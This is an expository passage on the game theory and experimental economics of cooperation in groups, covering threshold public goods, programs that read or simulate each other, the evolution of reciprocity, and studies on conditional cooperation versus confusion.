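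Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward, who devised the example of the two farmers behind the dike, argued in 1982 that many environmental goods have a similar structure. People can exploit a lake, a river or a fishery up to a critical level without much harm, but beyond that its value falls catastrophically. The sudden drop in their examples is natural, whereas in the public goods game, where each unit adds the same amount to the pot, it comes from the players' own rules about when to stop contributing. Conditional cooperation can therefore turn a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken, with the same difficulties over threats and early commitments.

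A strict rule, under which a single free rider ends cooperation, prevents free riding as long as everyone can still be influenced. If Rose knows the rule, she gets 2 by contributing and 1 by free riding, so she contributes. But if Bill has already committed to free riding, the group gives up 0.6 per person to punish him. The group then faces the same choice as a righteous driver in Chicken who sees that the other car will not swerve.

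Sometimes a group shouldn't aim for full cooperation. In Garrett Hardin's story of the tragedy of the commons, herdsmen ruin a shared pasture by each adding more cattle. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the pasture could support a few cows without noticeable damage, so leaving it unused would be wasteful. The herdsmen have to decide who may graze cows there, and they can't do so with a rule that only counts defectors.

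### Programs that read several others

Most work on programs that read each other covers only two players, including work by Duclaux and colleagues as recently as 2026. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, works for any number of players, but if five people each write a copy, a stray space in any one of them stops all five programs from cooperating.

Programs that search for proofs can do better. Suppose each of the five contributes if it finds a proof that the other four will. By Löb's theorem, all five then contribute, for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate. The argument also works for a tolerant program that needs only three others to contribute. Four such programs will contribute even if the fifth always defects, and the defector gets 2.6. If two of the five always defect, the other three can't prove that enough others will contribute, so they defect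 as well. Designers who expect tolerant opponents are therefore in the same game of Chicken as Rose and Bill.

Simulation is harder. With two opponents, the obvious extension of the ε-grounded program is to cooperate outright with probability ε and otherwise run both opponents' programs. But each of those programs may then run two more, so the simulations can multiply faster than they end.

Let h be the chance that such a program ever finishes. It finishes at once with probability ε, and otherwise only if both simulations finish:

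h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

This equation has the solutions h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below 1/2, the smaller solution is the correct one, so at ε = 0.1 the program finishes only one time in nine. It is certain to finish only if ε is at least 1/2.

With four opponents, ε must be at least 3/4 so that each program starts no more than one simulation on average. Such programs would contribute at least three-quarters of the time whatever Clara did. She would get at least 1 + 4 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 2.2 by always keeping her unit, so the programs wouldn't deter her from keeping it.

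In some games it is enough to simulate one other player chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues show this for a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where copying one random player sustains full cooperation if ε is at most 1/3. The same method works in the five-player public goods game. Suppose Clara defects with probability q and the others copy a random player. Each of them reaches her directly a quarter of the time and otherwise runs one of the other copiers. If p is the probability that a copier defects, then

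p = (1 − ε)(q/4 + 3p/4),

which gives p = (1 − ε)q / (1 + 3ε). Clara gains 0.6q by defecting and loses 1.6p through the copiers' responses. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if ε is at most 5/17, or about 0.29.

At ε = 0.1, a program that always defects makes each copier defect 69% of the time and scores about 1.5 on average. The copiers don't need to know who defected first, because each can punish the defector by withholding cooperation from everyone.

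### When the punisher must know who defected first

Cooper and colleagues also give an example in which copying a random player doesn't work. In a version with Ann, Rose and Bill, Rose and Bill can each either give all three players 3 points or keep 8 for themselves. Ann can leave the other two alone or move 3 points from one of them to the other.

If Rose and Bill both give and Ann does nothing, everyone gets 6. Rose can gain 5 by defecting. Bill can lower her payoff by 3 by defecting in response, and Ann can lower it by another 3. Neither punishment alone makes Rose's defection unprofitable, but the two together do.

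Suppose Ann's program runs one of the other two at random and sees Rose's program defect. Ann can't tell whether Rose's program defected first or ran Bill's program, saw it defect, and defected in response, as it should. If she punishes Rose when Bill's program defected first, she rewards Bill with 3 points. Cooper and colleagues prove that no choice of simulation probabilities solves this problem.

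The solution is to let all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers. Each program finds the first number below ε. If that number comes first in the sequence, the program moves immediately, without running any programs. If two numbers come before it, the program runs everybody's program twice, once with the first two numbers removed and once with only the first removed. The programs in the first run move immediately. Those in the second run receive the moves made in the first, and the real programs receive the moves from both runs.

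Every program works from the same history, as if all of them had played several rounds together, so Ann can look up who defected first and punish that player. The simulations always end, because each run uses a shorter part of the sequence. A program that stores earlier results needs only one simulation per player for each imagined round. Otherwise it would repeat the same simulations, and its average running time could be infinite.

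With these programs, Cooper and colleagues obtained a folk theorem for any number of players. If ε is small enough, the players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could hold that player to. The shared numbers also let them take turns or draw lots. In the five-player public goods game, each player can guarantee himself 1, so the theorem allows everyone to get 2, but also allows Clara to get 2.6 while the other four get 1.6.

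The theorem fails without shared random numbers. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example of three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone escapes with 14, and the others get nothing. If at least two pirates hire a lawyer, everybody gets 9 whatever the third one does. The other two can therefore punish a defector, but only if both hire a lawyer.

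If each program draws its own random numbers, its simulations may differ from the others'. Suppose one pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, and either always defects or always cooperates within another program's simulations. Each of the other two programs then simulates a defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other and of the pirate's actual move. Both hire the lawyer in only 9/16 of cases, leaving the pirate with 9. In the other 7/16, he averages 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 10 = 13. His overall average is 10.75, which is more than he would get by cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead of hiring the lawyer, he still averages about 10.66.

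Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely only on simulation cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared random numbers. Games in which the effects of the players' moves simply add up, such as the public goods game and the example with Ann, are an exception. In these games, programs with separate random numbers can sustain any outcome that the players could produce by randomising independently, as long as each gets strictly more than he could guarantee himself. In Ann's game, full cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6. The exception doesn't cover the five farmers behind the dike, because the value of one farmer's work depends on how many others turn up.

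### Reciprocity in large groups

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied the repeated many-player Prisoner's Dilemma in 1988. They found, according to Henrich and Boyd (2001), that natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless the members are very closely related.

A small calculation shows why reciprocity has trouble getting started. Suppose groups of five play the public goods game for an average of ten rounds. Reciprocators contribute in the first round and afterwards only if everybody else contributed in the round before. Everyone else always defects. A reciprocator gives up 0.6 in the first round. She gains 1 point in each of the nine later rounds if all four others are also reciprocators, and nothing otherwise. If r is the share of reciprocators in the population, they do better than defectors when

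9r⁴ > 0.6,

which means that r must be above 51%. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs and the same number of rounds, Tit for Tat needs a share of only 11%. With the multiplier still at 2, reciprocators need 76% in groups of ten and 89% in groups of twenty. Once reciprocators are common they can keep defectors out, but a few of them will almost never form a complete group.

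If reciprocators tolerate one defector in their group, they can spread once they make up about 37% of the population. Above about 75%, defectors do better again, because a defector is then often the only one in its group and so is tolerated. The population settles at about a quarter defectors, similar to the mixtures of types in Chicken.

Tolerating more defectors can make it harder for cooperators to do better than defectors. *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele* (2012) describes players who continue to cooperate only if cooperating has benefited them so far. In the five-player game, such a player would continue if two others contributed, because she would get 1.2 instead of 1. But however common these players were, they would do no better than defectors unless the game lasted about 43 rounds on average. The smallest successful groups gain too little to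 make up for what larger groups lose to free riders.

Reciprocators can also begin to spread if they meet each other more often than by chance, for example because they are relatives. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) argues that this can work even when groups exchange many members. Boyd et al. (2014) thought it unclear whether the low relatedness in human groups could have this effect in larger groups.

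Some later models are more favourable to reciprocity. Takezawa and Price (2010), in *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, replaced all-or-nothing rules with a graded response, in which each player adjusts his contribution to the others' average. One free rider then lowers everybody's contributions a little but doesn't end cooperation at once. Takezawa said in a talk on the model that this one change significantly altered the results and that Boyd and Richerson's conclusion had been premature.

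*Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014) looked for strategies that no other strategy could invade once a whole population had adopted them. Cooperative strategies of this kind were harder to sustain in larger groups. But some always existed, even in very large groups, if the population was much larger than the group and the strategies punished occasional defections strongly enough. A population may still be unlikely to find such a strategy, so this result is compatible with the difficulty of getting cooperation started.

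Groups can also punish free riders without withholding contributions from the common pot. In *Think global, act local* (2016), Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues had groups averaging 39 people play a public goods game. After each round, every player also played a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of two neighbours. People cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the pot, and low contributors gave more if both neighbours defected against them. The pairwise games let people punish free riders without hurting everyone else. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) proposes enforcing cooperation in a group by expelling defectors, which would also avoid hurting everyone else. Both methods require people to know who defected.

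Real groups often seem to end up either cooperating a lot or hardly at all. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports this pattern in public goods experiments in 134 Honduran villages. It notes that groups with more conditional cooperators tend to sustain cooperation, while defection spreads in groups with many selfish people. The pattern would arise if cooperation required a minimum share of conditional cooperators, but differences in the villages' norms or social ties could also produce it.

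### Conditional cooperators or confused learners?

In 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked people how much they would contribute to a public good for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About half said they would give more if the others gave more. Many later experiments repeated this finding, according to *De-biasing the Measurement of Conditional Cooperation* (Katuščák and Miklánek, 2025). People who answer this way seem to follow something like Gauthier's rule, even though keeping everything would always earn them more.

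In repeated games, contributions usually start fairly high and then fall. People may be conditional cooperators who give less because others gave less than they had hoped. Or they may start out confused about how to earn the most and gradually learn that contributing reduces their earnings. In most experiments it is hard to tell which explanation is right, because players see both what others contributed and what they themselves earned.

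In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) put 616 people in Lausanne into groups of four for nine rounds. Each person had 20 units per round, and the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6. To separate the two kinds of information, they showed people in some groups only what the others had contributed, in some only their own earnings, in some both and in some neither.

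Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among people who saw only their earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only the others' contributions. The declines averaged 3.6 and 1.9 percentage points a round. People who saw both kinds of information also reduced their contributions faster than those who saw only the others' contributions. Anyone who understood the game could have calculated their earnings from the contributions, so seeing the earnings as well should have made no difference. The faster decline is good evidence that many people were learning how to earn more.

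The evidence that players weren't responding to each other is weaker. Contributions fell 0.9 points a round faster among people who saw the others' contributions than among those who saw nothing. This difference was not statistically significant, but only 21 groups saw nothing, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.2 points faster to 0.5 points slower. So the experiment can't rule out a social effect as large as the effect of seeing one's earnings.

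Before the main game, everyone played one round with computers that chose at random. Nobody else could benefit from their contributions, yet 82% contributed something, and the average was 41% of their units, not far below the 47% to 49% in the first round with humans. Afterwards, only 25% knew that a player's most profitable contribution in a single round doesn't depend on what the others contribute. When asked about their motives, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, 6% to earn more than the others, 28% to avoid unequal outcomes and 12% to help the group.

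Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion from 237 published games. Answers to hypothetical questions are also open to doubt. In two studies cited in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half the participants looked like conditional cooperators even when playing with computers.

In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) tried to remove the confusion to see whether cooperation would disappear. They told some participants that contributing nothing would earn them the most, whatever the others did, and explained why. Of these participants, 67% were conditional cooperators, compared with 60% of those who received ordinary instructions. Participants given the explanation contributed slightly less on average, 8.0 units out of 20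 rather than 9.2, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 93 participants, the study could reliably detect only a drop of about 3.8 units or more. The explanation also did not significantly improve people's answers to questions about the game, so it may not have removed much confusion.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave people more training and found that they contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers. By their measure, no more than 4% misunderstood the game. They suggested that people who contributed when playing with computers might mainly be following social norms. If so, subtracting those contributions from what people give when playing with humans would underestimate how much cooperation is social.

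Two replies disputed their conclusion. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed out that 74% of participants in Wang's second experiment still gave the wrong answer to a comprehension question from an earlier study by Burton-Chellew. In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) objected that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with less training, and that people still contributed a lot when playing with computers. Wang and colleagues responded in *Reply to Strømland et al* that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

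These experiments make it likely that both confusion and social motives matter, but they don't establish how much each one matters. People who contribute more when playing with humans than with computers are responding to something besides their own earnings. A stated plan to match others' contributions is much weaker evidence of a person's motives, since many people make the same plan when playing with computers.

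Asking people whether they understood the game is not much help either, because those who misunderstood it may not know that they did. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found that people making a single decision did not contribute significantly more when contributions brought higher returns. Excluding the 2.8% who said they had not fully understood the task did not change the results.

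Strømland and colleagues suggest that a person may understand what every combination of contributions would pay, yet mistakenly believe that her own contribution can influence what the others give in the same round. This belief is false when people choose simultaneously and in private, though it would be true if the others were conditional cooperators who could see what she was going to do.
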